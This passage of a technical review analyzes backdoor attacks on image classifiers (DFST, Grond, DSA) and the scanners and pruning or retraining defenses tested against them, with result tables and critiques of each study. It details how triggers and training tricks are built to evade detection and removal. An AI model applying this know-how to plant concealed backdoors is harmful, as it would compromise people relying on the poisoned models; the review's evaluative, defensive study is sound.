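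Suppose λ is 0.5 and the largest clean activation in a layer is 4. A neuron must then rise by more than 2 to count. If a trigger raises five neurons by 10 each, the count is five, assuming they also meet the second condition. If it raises 50 neurons by 1 each, the total increase is the same but the count is zero.

The count would also fall if training had reduced the activations of the original five neurons without spreading the backdoor to others. The researchers could have distinguished this from spreading by pruning neurons in order of their response to the trigger and recording how many they could remove before the backdoor failed, but the 2020 paper doesn't include this test.

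The drop in usable neurons is better evidence that single neurons had become less informative. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the remaining compromised neurons were working in combination. But a backdoor that needs several neurons isn't necessarily spread across many, and it may even be easier to prune. If five neurons must activate together, ABS may miss the backdoor because raising one neuron's activation doesn't trigger it, but pruning any one of the five disables it. The defender would have to prune all five if each could trigger the backdoor alone.

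### Three scanners

Cheng and colleagues tested DFST against the scanners ABS, Neural Cleanse and Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP). The table gives results for the first two. ABS flagged a model if it could rebuild a trigger from at least one neuron, and Neural Cleanse flagged models that scored above 2.

| Dataset | Architecture | Neurons usable by ABS before detoxification | After | Neural Cleanse score |
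|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NiN | 1 | None | 1.63 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 4 | None | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet32 | 2 | None | 1.79 |
| Traffic signs | NiN | 3 | None | 1.85 |
| Traffic signs | VGG | 5 | None | 1.53 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet32 | None | None | 1.92 |
| Faces | VGG | None | None | 1.44 |
| Faces | ResNet50 | None | None | 1.80 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) | ResNet101 | None | None | 1.31 |

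ABS detected five of the nine models before detoxification and none afterward. In the other four, the sunset trigger alone was enough to evade ABS.

The failure of Neural Cleanse is less surprising, because it looks for an unusually small patch and a sunset effect covers the whole image.

ULP learns a set of input patterns that make clean and backdoored models respond differently. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 500 clean and 500 backdoored models from TrojAI, a U.S. government competition in detecting backdoors. It reached 95% accuracy on those same models, which leaves open how well it would detect ordinary backdoors in new ones. They could test it on only three DFST models, the two face models and the ImageNet one, because ULP was trained on high-resolution images. It missed all three. ABS had missed the same three models before detoxification, so they are a poor test of what detoxification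 adds.

A complicated trigger can defeat ABS even if the attacker makes no effort to hide the neurons, because ABS's single layer can't imitate the trigger. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *BEAGLE*, ran ABS on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, with its settings adjusted for filters. It classified 90% of the models correctly when the trigger was Nashville, an Instagram filter that changes the values in one color channel. Its accuracy was 60% for Toaster, another Instagram filter, and 55% for WaNet, which warps the image, compared with 50% for guessing.

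Cheng, Tao and colleagues also developed a method that takes ten triggered images, separates the trigger from the original picture, and uses it to design a scanner for other models. They reported a detection accuracy of 0.9 for the attacks they studied, including DFST, so a defender who has captured a few sunset images may be able to find DFST in models that ABS would miss.

### The 2025 retest

The 2020 tests checked whether scanners could detect DFST. Xu, Koffas and colleagues later tested whether defenders could remove it, using ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate. The last column gives their results for BadNets, an ordinary patch backdoor not designed to be hidden.

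| Defense | DFST: clean accuracy | DFST: attack success | BadNets: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 94.8% | 93.8% | 71.7% |
| ANP | 94.6% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| CLP | 92.4% | 3.5% | 49.0% |
| RNP | 93.3% | 12.7% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning only | 95.0% | 2.1% | 44.0% |
| FT-SAM | 94.7% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| I-BAU | 89.8% | 19.1% | 76.0% |
| FST | 93.1% | 2.7% | 13.1% |
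| BTI-DBF(U) | 90.4% | 22.3% | 13.1% |

Only Fine-Pruning left DFST mostly intact. DFST did worse than BadNets against six of the nine defenses, so the extra work of generating sunset-style images and detoxifying the model gave it no general resistance to removal.

The CLP result is the clearest evidence that this backdoor was not spread widely. CLP prunes only outlying channels, so it would have missed a backdoor spread evenly over a tenth or more of a layer. It nearly eliminated this one, so the backdoor must have depended on a small number of outlying channels. Detoxification doesn't prevent this dependence, because it works on activations and doesn't limit the size of the weights.

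ANP removed the backdoor almost as completely and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. The neurons it pruned can't have been very important for normal classification, so sharing neurons with that task doesn't seem to have protected the backdoor either.

The 93.8% attack success rate after Fine-Pruning is hard to interpret because fine-tuning alone reduced attack success to 2.1%. Fine-Pruning removes dormant neurons and then fine-tunes, and the removal shouldn't protect a backdoor from the same retraining. Xu, Koffas and colleagues also gave Fine-Pruning more data, 5% of the clean training set compared with 1% for fine-tuning alone. The two procedures may have used different training settings, in which case the high figure could reflect weak fine-tuning more than any resistance to pruning.

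*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a later study also led by DFST's lead author, Siyuan Cheng, points to the same problem. Every defense in its experiments had access to 5% of the clean data. The study's averages over 14 attacks imply that DFST succeeded about 14% of the time after Fine-Pruning, 20% after ANP and 35% after fine-tuning alone. Fine-Pruning did better than fine-tuning, the reverse of the 2025 result on the same architecture and dataset. ANP removed most of the backdoor in both studies.

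The original paper had also suggested that DFST could survive retraining. Cheng and colleagues retrained six detoxified models on clean images altered to mislead them, a process called adversarial training. The attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time in every model. A backdoor triggered by a simple filter succeeded only 42% to 44% of the time on traffic signs after the stronger of the two adversarial training methods.

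Differences between versions of the attack may explain some of the disagreement. The developers later released a faster version of DFST, which uses a ready-made style-transfer network and runs detoxification during every training epoch.

### Conspicuous neurons after detoxification

Cheng, Shen and colleagues once described DFST mainly as a trigger spread over a larger set of neurons. They now attribute its persistence to "hybrid neurons", which respond to both normal features and the trigger.

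They also found that some neurons still had much higher activations on triggered images than on clean ones in all the backdoored models, including the DFST one. They measured this on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images, using the 1% of neurons in one layer that mattered most to each model's output on triggered images.

Their defense, UNIT, uses this difference without deleting any neurons. It gives each neuron a maximum activation and reduces anything higher to that level. The defender first sets each limit four standard deviations above the neuron's average activation on clean images, then tightens the limits as long as accuracy on a small set of clean images stays within two points of its original level.

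Using one rule to set the activation limits for all neurons worked poorly against DFST. With limits 3.5 standard deviations above the average for clean images, the attack still succeeded 20% of the time, and clean accuracy was 90%. Lowering the limits to 1.5 standard deviations reduced attack success to 4%, but clean accuracy fell to 40%. Some of the trigger's signal evidently lay within the range of activations that the model needs for clean images.

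Fitting a separate limit to each neuron worked much better. It lowered DFST's success rate from 99.8% to 4.0%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.6%.

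## Grond: suppressing prominent neurons after every training epoch

Detoxification left DFST vulnerable to CLP because detoxification doesn't limit a channel's weights. Xu and Koffas's attack, Grond, does limit them. After every training epoch, the attacker runs a test like CLP's on their own model and overwrites the weights of any channel that stands out. The backdoor survives only if the model can implement it without such channels.

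The idea for Grond came from a survey of 12 earlier attacks, each of which failed against at least one of nine pruning and retraining defenses. In the backdoored ResNet-18 models, a few of the 512 channels in the last block had a much higher TAC than the others.

Grond's attacker controls training and gives users the finished model. The attacker could therefore relabel images from other classes, but still uses clean-label poisoning. Relabeling made the backdoor easier to remove in most of Xu and Koffas's tests.

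### A trigger built from the target class's own features

Grond's trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a change to an image that is usually too faint for a person to notice but makes a model misclassify the image. Such perturbations also exist for models without a backdoor. The standard way to find one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *No Time to Spare* (Xu, 2025) describes as a repeated search from a random starting point. At each step, the attacker calculates how every pixel affects the model's error, changes the pixels slightly to increase that error, and keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

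PGD normally produces a different perturbation for each image. Grond needs one pattern that works on all of them and leads to one class. The attacker first trains a separate model, the surrogate, on clean data. They then search for the pattern δ that minimizes

average over images *x* of *L*(*f*ₛ(*x* + δ), *t*), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

where *f*ₛ is the surrogate, *t* is the target class and *L* is the classification loss. On CIFAR-10, ε was 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The attacker adds δ to some of the target class's training images and trains the model that they will hand over. Later, adding the same δ to any image activates the backdoor.

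The pattern δ pushes other images toward the target class even in the surrogate, which has no backdoor. Training only has to strengthen a response that the model would have anyway, so it needs smaller changes to the weights than it would for a yellow square. The square has no connection to the target class before training, so the model has to learn to detect it and then give it enough influence to override everything else in the image.

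Xu and Koffas compared this pattern with two others of the same strength, keeping the rest of the Grond procedure the same. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Trigger | No defense | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| PGD, computed separately for each image | 69.3% | 46.6% | 24.6% |
| One PGD pattern for all images | 98.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |

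Random noise failed as a trigger even without a defense. The poisoned images all had correct labels, so the model could learn to classify them from their normal content and ignore the noise.

Xu and Koffas also tried a small picture of a car as the trigger. After they pasted it onto training images labeled "airplane", the model classified other images containing it as airplanes 94.4% of the time. CLP only reduced that to 93.5%, but FT-SAM cut it to 31.4%. Resistance to CLP therefore doesn't require a trigger that resembles the target class, while resistance to FT-SAM seems to depend much more on that resemblance. But when cars were the target class, the car picture succeeded only 74.6% of the time without a defense and 9.4% after FT-SAM, which fits this account badly because the picture should have been an ideal trigger. Xu and Koffas suggest that a single picture represents a class less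 well than a perturbation does.

Because δ can mislead models that have no backdoor, some of Grond's success could come from ordinary adversarial vulnerability, which backdoor defenses are not meant to remove. Testing δ on a clean model of the same design would check this directly. Xu and Koffas included a clean model in one experiment but reported no attack success rate for it.

A test of adversarial training offers indirect evidence that the model learned a special response to Grond's pattern. Adversarial training raised ResNet-18's accuracy on images attacked with PGD from 3.8% to 62.2%, so perturbations tailored to each image caused errors on at most 38% of images. Grond's single pattern still produced the target class 89.7% of the time. Adversarial training did weaken the backdoor somewhat, lowering its success rate from 98.0% to 89.7% in ResNet-18 and from 81.1% to 64.3% in DenseNet121.

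### Adversarial Backdoor Injection

Xu and Koffas call the second part of Grond Adversarial Backdoor Injection. At the end of each epoch, the attacker applies this rule to every channel *k* of every layer *l*:

θₗᵏ ← mean(θₗ)  if σ(θₗᵏ) > mean(σ(θₗ)) + *u* · std(σ(θₗ))

θₗᵏ stays the same otherwise

Here θₗᵏ is the channel's weights and mean(θₗ) is the average weights of all channels in the layer. σ is CLP's upper bound on how much a channel can amplify a change in the input, std is the standard deviation over the same channels, and *u* sets the cutoff, as it does in CLP. Xu and Koffas used *u* = 3.

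CLP sets the weights of outlying channels to zero. When Xu and Koffas tried this during training, the model failed to converge. They don't explain why, but a channel with zero weights stops passing on information the model needs for normal classification, whereas one with average weights still responds to images and can be adapted in the next epoch.

The rule favors spreading for the same reason that CLP misses evenly spread backdoors: no single channel crosses the cutoff.

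Grond spreads the backdoor by suppressing outlying channels after every epoch, without a term in the training loss that encourages spreading. The suppression removes any version of the backdoor that relies on those channels, and the model has to learn the backdoor again in the next epoch. After 200 epochs, the remaining versions are those that don't rely on outlying channels.

The rule limits only how far a channel's weights can stand out. A backdoor could also satisfy it by sharing without spreading, using a few channels with weights of ordinary size, especially if the trigger resembles features that the model already detects. Clean accuracy fell when Xu and Koffas pruned the channels with the highest TAC, but either sharing or spreading would produce that drop.

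The attacker could replace σ with another measure, such as the difference between a channel's outputs on clean and triggered images. Xu and Koffas chose σ because it can be calculated from the weights alone, which keeps training fast.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main tests used ResNet-18 with birds as the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of birds, a tenth of the total, so at a poisoning rate of 5%, half of them contained the trigger. At 1% the attacker altered 500 images, and at 0.5%, 250. The table gives attack success rates, with clean accuracy for the 1% model. The last column shows Narcissus, the strongest of the 12 earlier attacks in these tests. Like Grond, it uses clean-label poisoning and a trigger made from the target class's features, but its attacker doesn't control training.

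| Defense | Grond, 5% | Grond, 1% | Grond, 0.5% | Clean accuracy, Grond 1% | Narcissus, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 93.5% | 92.9% | 94.3% | 99.6% |
| Fine-Pruning | 99.7% | 96.3% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 96.5% |
| ANP | 94.0% | 91.5% | 84.0% | 92.9% | 49.2% |
| CLP | 87.9% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| RNP | 85.2% | 94.9% | 84.6% | 92.1% | 94.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 94.3% | 85.5% | 83.0% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
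| FT-SAM | 80.1% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 92.8% | 24.0% |
| I-BAU | 93.9% | 91.3% | 79.7% | 87.9% | 51.7% |
| FST | 99.9% | 96.6% | 92.7% | 93.2% | 54.2% |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 99.0% | 88.7% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 98.1% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, Grond's attack success rate was between 87.6% and 96.3% after the four pruning defenses, and between 79.2% and 96.6% after the five retraining defenses. FT-SAM was the most effective defense at all three poisoning rates, but it never reduced the success rate below 76%. I-BAU lowered the clean accuracy of the model trained with 1% poisoning by more than six points and barely weakened the backdoor.

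Grond outperforms Narcissus mostly against defenses that retrain the model. At a 5% poisoning rate, its average success rate was 7 points higher after pruning and 29 points higher after retraining. Narcissus did better than Grond against CLP, the defense that Grond copies, so a backdoor can evidently avoid outlying channels even if the attacker doesn't suppress them.

Small differences in the table may mean little. As the poisoning rate drops, attack success after RNP rises from 85% to 95% and then falls back to 85%, for no obvious reason. Variation this large could easily hide an effect of five or ten points.

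### Traffic signs and ImageNet

Xu and Koffas repeated the tests with three defenses on German traffic signs (GTSRB) and on ImageNet200, a set of 200 classes from the ImageNet photograph collection. They used ResNet-18 for the signs and InceptionNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional network, for the photographs. On ImageNet200, Grond poisoned 0.25% of the training images, which was half of the images in the target class, stingrays.

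The table compares Grond with AdvDoor, an earlier attack that they ran with the same trigger and target class but without the injection step.

| Dataset | Attack | No defense | FT-SAM | I-BAU | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Grond | 95.4% | 71.8% | 94.3% | 93.2% |
| GTSRB | AdvDoor | 100% | 32.3% | 38.2% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet200 | Grond | 94.1% | 95.1% | 87.8% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet200 | AdvDoor | 100% | 98.9% | 61.3% | 100% |

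On traffic signs, Grond did much better than AdvDoor against all three defenses. On ImageNet200 it did better only against I-BAU, so its high success rates after CLP and FT-SAM can't be attributed to the injection step. CLP seems to work poorly on this network in general, since it also left WaNet with a success rate of 99.8% and a plain BadNets patch with 64.9%.

The comparison is uneven because the default poisoning rate for the other attacks was 5%, twenty times Grond's rate on ImageNet200. Xu and Koffas also had to weaken FT-SAM on ImageNet200 by shortening its retraining to 25 epochs, because the default settings reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%. They argue that this made no difference, because FT-SAM usually needed no more than 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. The shortened version removed BadNets, cutting its success rate to 2.2%.

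### Training without the injection step

A better way to measure the effect of the injection step is to train otherwise identical models with and without it. Xu and Koffas did this on CIFAR-10 with two networks.

| Network | Injection step | No defense | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 98.6% | 4.0% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 98.0% | 87.9% | 80.1% |
| InceptionNeXt | No | 96.8% | 96.6% | 2.4% |
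| InceptionNeXt | Yes | 96.9% | 96.9% | 92.0% |

The step made a large difference in both networks, but against different defenses. In ResNet-18, it mainly helped the backdoor survive CLP, which was almost guaranteed because training had applied CLP's own test 200 times, with the threshold CLP's developers use on CIFAR-10. In InceptionNeXt, CLP failed with or without the step.

The FT-SAM results are stronger evidence because FT-SAM wasn't used in training. With InceptionNeXt, the attack success rate after FT-SAM was 2.4% without the injection step and 92.0% with it. Xu and Koffas's explanation is that FT-SAM focuses on large weights, and the injection step keeps weights small. They compared the weights of 512 neurons before and after FT-SAM. In a BadNets model, a few neurons changed far more than the rest, while in the Grond model the changes were smaller and no neuron stood out.

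The clean labels also seem to matter. When Xu and Koffas instead relabeled triggered images from other classes, the attack succeeded 100% of the time without a defense, but FT-SAM removed the backdoor completely at a 5% poisoning rate. They suggest that relabeling blurs the link between each class's features and its correct label. But with 0.5% of the images relabeled, the attack still succeeded 99.0% of the time after FT-SAM and 97.0% after CLP, both higher than for the clean-label version at the same rate. So relabeling doesn't always make the backdoor easier to remove, and the number of relabeled images may matter as much as the labels.

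They also tried to make the attack work without controlling training. Instead of using the injection step, they added the trigger to a small number of images from every other class and kept the correct labels, much as Qi and colleagues did in Adap-Blend. The attack stopped working when they added many such images. With the fewest, it succeeded 90.8% of the time, but CLP cut that to 5.8%. No amount in between produced a backdoor that survived CLP.

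### Other networks

Grond was less reliable on networks other than ResNet-18. The next table gives its attack success rates for four of them on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate. The second column lists the surrogate network Xu and Koffas used to make the trigger.

| Network | Surrogate | No defense | FT-SAM | I-BAU | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 78.4% | 14.5% | 92.7% |
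| VGG16 | VGG16 | 90.1% | 95.1% | 76.5% | 90.6% |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet-18 | 95.6% | 23.9% | 48.1% | 88.9% |
| DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 | 81.1% | 16.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-18 | 96.2% | 71.1% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B0 | 92.6% | 71.2% | 92.1% | 68.7% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 91.8% | 2.2% | 91.7% | 3.8% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 96.2% | 90.1% | 97.2% | 97.3% |

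Xu and Koffas count an attack as failed if its success rate drops below 60%. By that standard, Grond failed in 7 of these 24 tests, including all four tests of FT-SAM and I-BAU on DenseNet121.

All the models in the InceptionNeXt-Tiny rows went through the injection step, but FT-SAM reduced attack success to 2.2% when the trigger came from ResNet-18 and only to 90.1% when it came from the same kind of network. Xu and Koffas suspect that the ResNet-18 trigger transfers badly because InceptionNeXt uses much larger filters. In this network, the backdoor needed both the injection step and a well-matched trigger to survive FT-SAM, and removing either one reduced success to about 2%. An attacker who controls training can always make the surrogate match, so the rows with matching surrogates are the fairer test of Grond.

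The injection rule doesn't apply directly to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches and lack the channels that CLP measures. Xu and Koffas treated each attention head, a unit that controls which patches influence one another, as a neuron. They measured the most that a head's weights could stretch an input and halved the weights of outlying heads. They trained eight transformers this way, each with 85 to 304 million weights, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet200. The attack still succeeded 85% to nearly 100% of the time after fine-tuning, FT-SAM or FST.

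They suggest that large models make it easier to hide a backdoor. The trigger's ε was also 16, twice that of the one for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It's hard to tell how much halving the weights contributed because there is no version of these models trained without the injection step.

### Adding noise to the model

ANP depends on backdoor neurons being unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. To test whether a defender could exploit this sensitivity against Grond, Xu and Koffas added noise to the model's batch-normalization layers. These layers multiply each channel's output by a learned weight and add a learned bias, so the noise directly affects every channel.

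| Largest noise | Clean model: accuracy | Grond: clean accuracy | Grond: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.8% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.1 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 98.0% |
| 0.2 | 93.8% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| 0.3 | 91.2% | 90.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.4 | 85.7% | 88.3% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 84.3% | 99.7% |

Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the two models, so a defender could not have used the drop to tell which one was backdoored. This helps explain why ANP had little success against Grond.

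The attack success rates are harder to interpret. If the noise is random, a spread backdoor should survive it, because errors in many neurons tend to cancel out. In the toy layer, where the trigger raises the sum of 100 neurons by 50, suppose noise changes each neuron's response by about 30%, independently of the others. The total would typically vary by only 1.5 for the spread backdoor, compared with 15 for a backdoor in one neuron. But a concentrated backdoor might also survive if its signal is strong enough, and Xu and Koffas didn't report the same test on an ordinary backdoored model.

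Attack success also rose slightly as accuracy fell. Wu and Wang found that noise makes backdoored models misclassify clean images as the target class. If that happened here, some of the successes would have occurred without the trigger, and the pattern of errors might have exposed the backdoor. The test measured how many clean images the model got wrong but did not record which classes it chose for them.

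### The strength of the defenses

Xu and Koffas, who designed Grond, also ran the defenses against it, using the default settings from public code. Fine-Pruning and BTI-DBF had 5% of the training data, CLP needed none, and the other pruning and retraining defenses had 1%, or 500 images on CIFAR-10. Default settings are a reasonable model of a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect, but they may understate what each defense can do.

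FT-SAM is the clearest case. Zhu and colleagues, who developed it, gave it 5% of the training data, five times as much as it had here. Even with less data, it was the most effective defense against Grond on CIFAR-10, so more data might well have lowered Grond's 77% to 80% success rates.

Results for ordinary backdoors also suggest that some defenses underperformed. CLP and I-BAU both left BadNets, the simplest attack in the study, largely effective, although CLP had done far better in its developers' own tests. But with the same settings, these defenses almost eliminated several other backdoors, including WaNet, so weak defenses can't explain all of Grond's success.

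A defender could also accept a larger loss of accuracy. CLP left the accuracy of the 1% model unchanged at 94.3%, so it had removed almost nothing that accuracy depended on. A threshold below *u* = 3 would prune channels that the injection step had not changed. Those channels might carry part of the backdoor, normal features, or both.

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) cites a review by Abad and colleagues that found large differences across the field in how papers set up experiments, choose settings and define what the attacker and defender can do. Comparing Grond's success rates with those that other papers report for other attacks is therefore risky.

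### The 2026 retest

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, trained Grond again in a comparison of ten attacks. The team included Xu and Picek, two of Grond's four developers, so the retest isn't independent. It covers three new datasets: CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table gives attack success rates in ResNet-18 before any defense.

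| Dataset | Higher poisoning rate | Grond, higher rate | Grond, 0.3% | BadNets, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 92.9% | 76.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 58.7% | 43.5% | 99.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.4% | 76.3% | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Imagenette | 5% | 60.2% | 1.8% | 86.7% |

Clean accuracy was never more than 0.7 points below that of a clean model. But the attack was much less effective than the 2025 results had suggested. Even on CIFAR-10 at a 0.3% poisoning rate, it succeeded 76.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% in the original paper. One difference is the target class, which was airplanes in the retest and birds in the original.

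The low poisoning rates on the other datasets partly reflect clean-label poisoning. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up only 1% of the training set, so a rate of 0.7% means altering 70% of the target class. Imagenette has fewer than 10,000 training images, so 0.3% is fewer than 30 images. The 1.8% result on Imagenette also shows that the trigger pattern has almost no effect on some models unless they have learned the backdoor, further evidence that Grond's success isn't due only to ordinary adversarial vulnerability.

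Tajalli and colleagues also measured the models' weights and channels. Grond left the smallest traces in them of the ten attacks, averaged over the datasets. It still ranked first when they excluded models in which an attack succeeded less than 80% of the time, although only one Grond model, the 5% one on CIFAR-10, remained.

A defender who had clean models of the same design could look for layers whose channels are too even. Grond's injection step removes outlying channels whether or not they are related to the backdoor, and ordinary training evidently produces some. On CIFAR-10, the largest value of CLP's bound in any channel was 6.1 in a clean model but only 3.6 and 3.2 in the two Grond models. It was also lower than in a clean model on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, but slightly higher on Tiny-ImageNet. The test would be rough, since this value varied by about 17% when the researchers retrained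 four other attacks from different random starting points.

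## Attacks that resist pruning through poisoned data alone

Grond depends on control of training, and none of the versions that Xu and Koffas planted with poisoned data alone survived CLP. An attacker who can only poison data can't overwrite the channels that stand out. They can choose only the trigger, which images carry it and how those images are labeled, and hope that ordinary training produces a backdoor without separate neurons. Adap-Blend, which gives half of its triggered images their correct labels, had some success this way.

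Wang and colleagues published a more elaborate attempt, the density-aware sample-specific attack (DSA), in May 2026. The attacker trains a generator network that makes a different faint change to each image, altering no pixel value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker then applies it to between 0.5% and 5% of the training images, relabels them as the target class and releases the dataset.

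### Two goals from one mixture

Wang and colleagues derive the generator's task from the data that the victim will train on. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of clean images at *x*, meaning how common images like *x* are among clean ones, and *q*(*x*) the density of triggered images. With a poisoning rate of ρ, the training images have the density

(1 − ρ) · *p*(*x*) + ρ · *q*(*x*)

Let μ(*x*) be the probability that a clean image *x* belongs to the target class. If the victim's model learns the correct probabilities for its training data, it gives the target class the probability

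μₚ(*x*) = [(1 − ρ) · *p*(*x*) · μ(*x*) + ρ · *q*(*x*)] / [(1 − ρ) · *p*(*x*) + ρ · *q*(*x*)]

Only the ratio of the two densities matters here, *r*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*). The formula is easier to read with one more quantity, the share of training images at *x* that carry the trigger:

*s*(*x*) = ρ / [(1 − ρ) · *r*(*x*) + ρ]

The poisoned model's probability is then μ(*x*) + (1 − μ(*x*)) · *s*(*x*). The attacker wants this to stay close to μ(*x*) on clean images and close to 1 on triggered ones, so they minimize two losses:

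*L*₁ = average over clean images of (1 − μ(*x*)) · *s*(*x*)

*L*₂ = average over triggered images of (1 − μ(*x*)) · (1 − *s*(*x*))

Both are small if *r*(*x*) is large on clean images and tiny on triggered ones, so triggered images should lie where clean images are rare. At a poisoning rate of 1%, *s*(*x*) reaches one half only where the density of triggered images is 99 times that of clean ones, and 99% only where it is about 9,800 times as high.

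This is nearly the opposite of adversarial embedding, in which Tan and Shokri tried to make clean and triggered inputs indistinguishable inside the model. A detector that knew both densities would use *s*(*x*) as the probability that an image is poisoned, and DSA's attacker wants that probability to be close to 1.

The generator can also lower *L*₂ through the factor 1 − μ(*x*). If it makes an image look so much like the target class that even a clean model would assign it to that class, the loss is small no matter how common such images are.

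### Training the generator

The attacker doesn't know *r*(*x*), and it changes whenever the generator does. They therefore train a second network to estimate how the log density changes along a path of noisy blends between clean and triggered images. Adding up these changes gives log *r*(*x*). The attacker alternates between 400 training steps for the estimator and 30 for the generator, and repeats the cycle 150 times. The generator minimizes

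0.3 · *L*₁ + 0.7 · *L*₂ + 0.01 · *L*₃

where *L*₃ is the loss of a clean surrogate classifier when the triggered images have the target label. Wang and colleagues added it because the density estimates are unstable early in training. It pushes the images toward the target class's features, much as Grond's trigger does. The surrogate also supplies the estimate of μ(*x*) in the other two losses. Training the generator for CIFAR-10 took 162 minutes.

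### Two pruning tests on one dataset

Wang and colleagues tested pruning on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. Under Fine-Pruning, attack success stayed near 100% until they had deleted almost all 512 filters in the layer, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed too. RNP, which looks for filters whose influence falls as a damaged model recovers, found almost nothing to prune at any threshold, and attack success remained at 100%. RNP neutralized each of the other attacks by a threshold of 0.3.

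Tests of two defenses on one dataset are too limited to support the paper's claim of "complete immunity" to neuron pruning. The paper didn't test ANP or CLP, which had removed many backdoors that Fine-Pruning missed. Because of the order in which Fine-Pruning deletes filters, the results also don't show how many filters carry the trigger.

The RNP result is more informative, because RNP tends to fail when the trigger relies on the same filters as normal classification. Those shared filters would be enough to explain the result, even if the trigger were not spread across many filters. Wang and colleagues have the trigger, so they could check for spreading by ranking the filters by TAC, as Xu and Koffas did for Grond.

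There is also an unexplained difference in clean accuracy between the model in the RNP test (95%) and the DSA models in the main CIFAR-10 results (about 91%). RNP pruned almost nothing, so pruning can't account for the four extra points. The pruning tests may have used differently trained models.

### Retraining with clean data

Wang and colleagues argue that DSA should resist retraining because a clean image mainly corrects the model's behavior on similar images. If few clean images resemble the triggered images, retraining is unlikely to change how the model classifies the triggered images.

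They tested three methods, each with a clean set 2% as large as the training set. FST moves the last layer's weights away from their original values. FT-init replaces the last layer with a new one and retrains the model. FE-tuning retrains only part of the model. The table gives DSA's attack success rate, followed in parentheses by the highest rate among six other poisoning-only attacks.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | After FST | After FE-tuning | After FT-init |
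|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 87.8% (13.8%) | 75.1% (10.9%) | 99.9% (58.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 79.4% (8.6%) | 62.4% (9.6%) | 100% (57.4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 60.2% (5.2%) | 58.9% (9.0%) | 100% (51.6%) |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 5% | 52.3% (0.6%) | 74.8% (90.1%) | 69.1% (88.4%) |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1% | 40.2% (0.4%) | 81.3% (80.0%) | 72.8% (81.6%) |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.5% | 71.3% (0.2%) | 84.1% (61.2%) | 89.8% (71.3%) |
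| TinyImageNet | 5% | 55.8% (6.8%) | 60.3% (18.2%) | 79.2% (57.6%) |
| TinyImageNet | 1% | 43.3% (3.1%) | 41.1% (13.6%) | 72.4% (50.8%) |
| TinyImageNet | 0.5% | 31.5% (1.3%) | 38.0% (9.9%) | 64.6% (41.4%) |

FST nearly eliminated most of the other attacks. DSA did much better against it, but still lost about half of its success on traffic signs and TinyImageNet. The paper reports that DSA leads by 50 to 85 points after fine-tuning defenses, but on TinyImageNet its lead over the next best attack after FST was only 30 to 49 points. On traffic signs, SSBA, an older attack with a different trigger for each image, beat DSA in three of the six tests of FE-tuning and FT-init.

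The paper describes the defenses inconsistently. According to the main text, FE-tuning retrains only the feature extractor (the layers before the last one), but according to the appendix, it retrains only the last layer. The appendix also describes FST as updating selected weights, which doesn't match the method FST's developers published.

Results for FST also vary widely between studies. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, FST cut the plain Blended attack's success rate to 2.1% here but left it at 100% in Xu and Koffas's tests, which used a different trigger image. So DSA's 87.8% is hard to compare with Grond's 99.9% in those tests.

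### Is it the low density?

A plain patch also meets DSA's density criterion. Clean photographs almost never contain a bright square in the same corner, so *r*(*x*) is close to zero on patched images. Yet FST reduced BadNets, which uses such a patch, to 5.3% in the same CIFAR-10 experiment, so the rarity of triggered images can't explain DSA's resistance.

Wang and colleagues argue in their paper that what matters is rarity in the feature space of the victim's model, where patched images may land among clean ones. But their estimator works on the images themselves, and they didn't measure where the triggered images land in that space.

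The FT-init results suggest a different explanation. A new last layer learns the target class only from clean images, so it has no information about the trigger. If it still assigns nearly all triggered images to that class, their features must point in much the same direction as those of clean target-class images. The triggered features could lie farther out in that direction, where clean images are rare, but the layer would still assign them to the target class because they resemble it.

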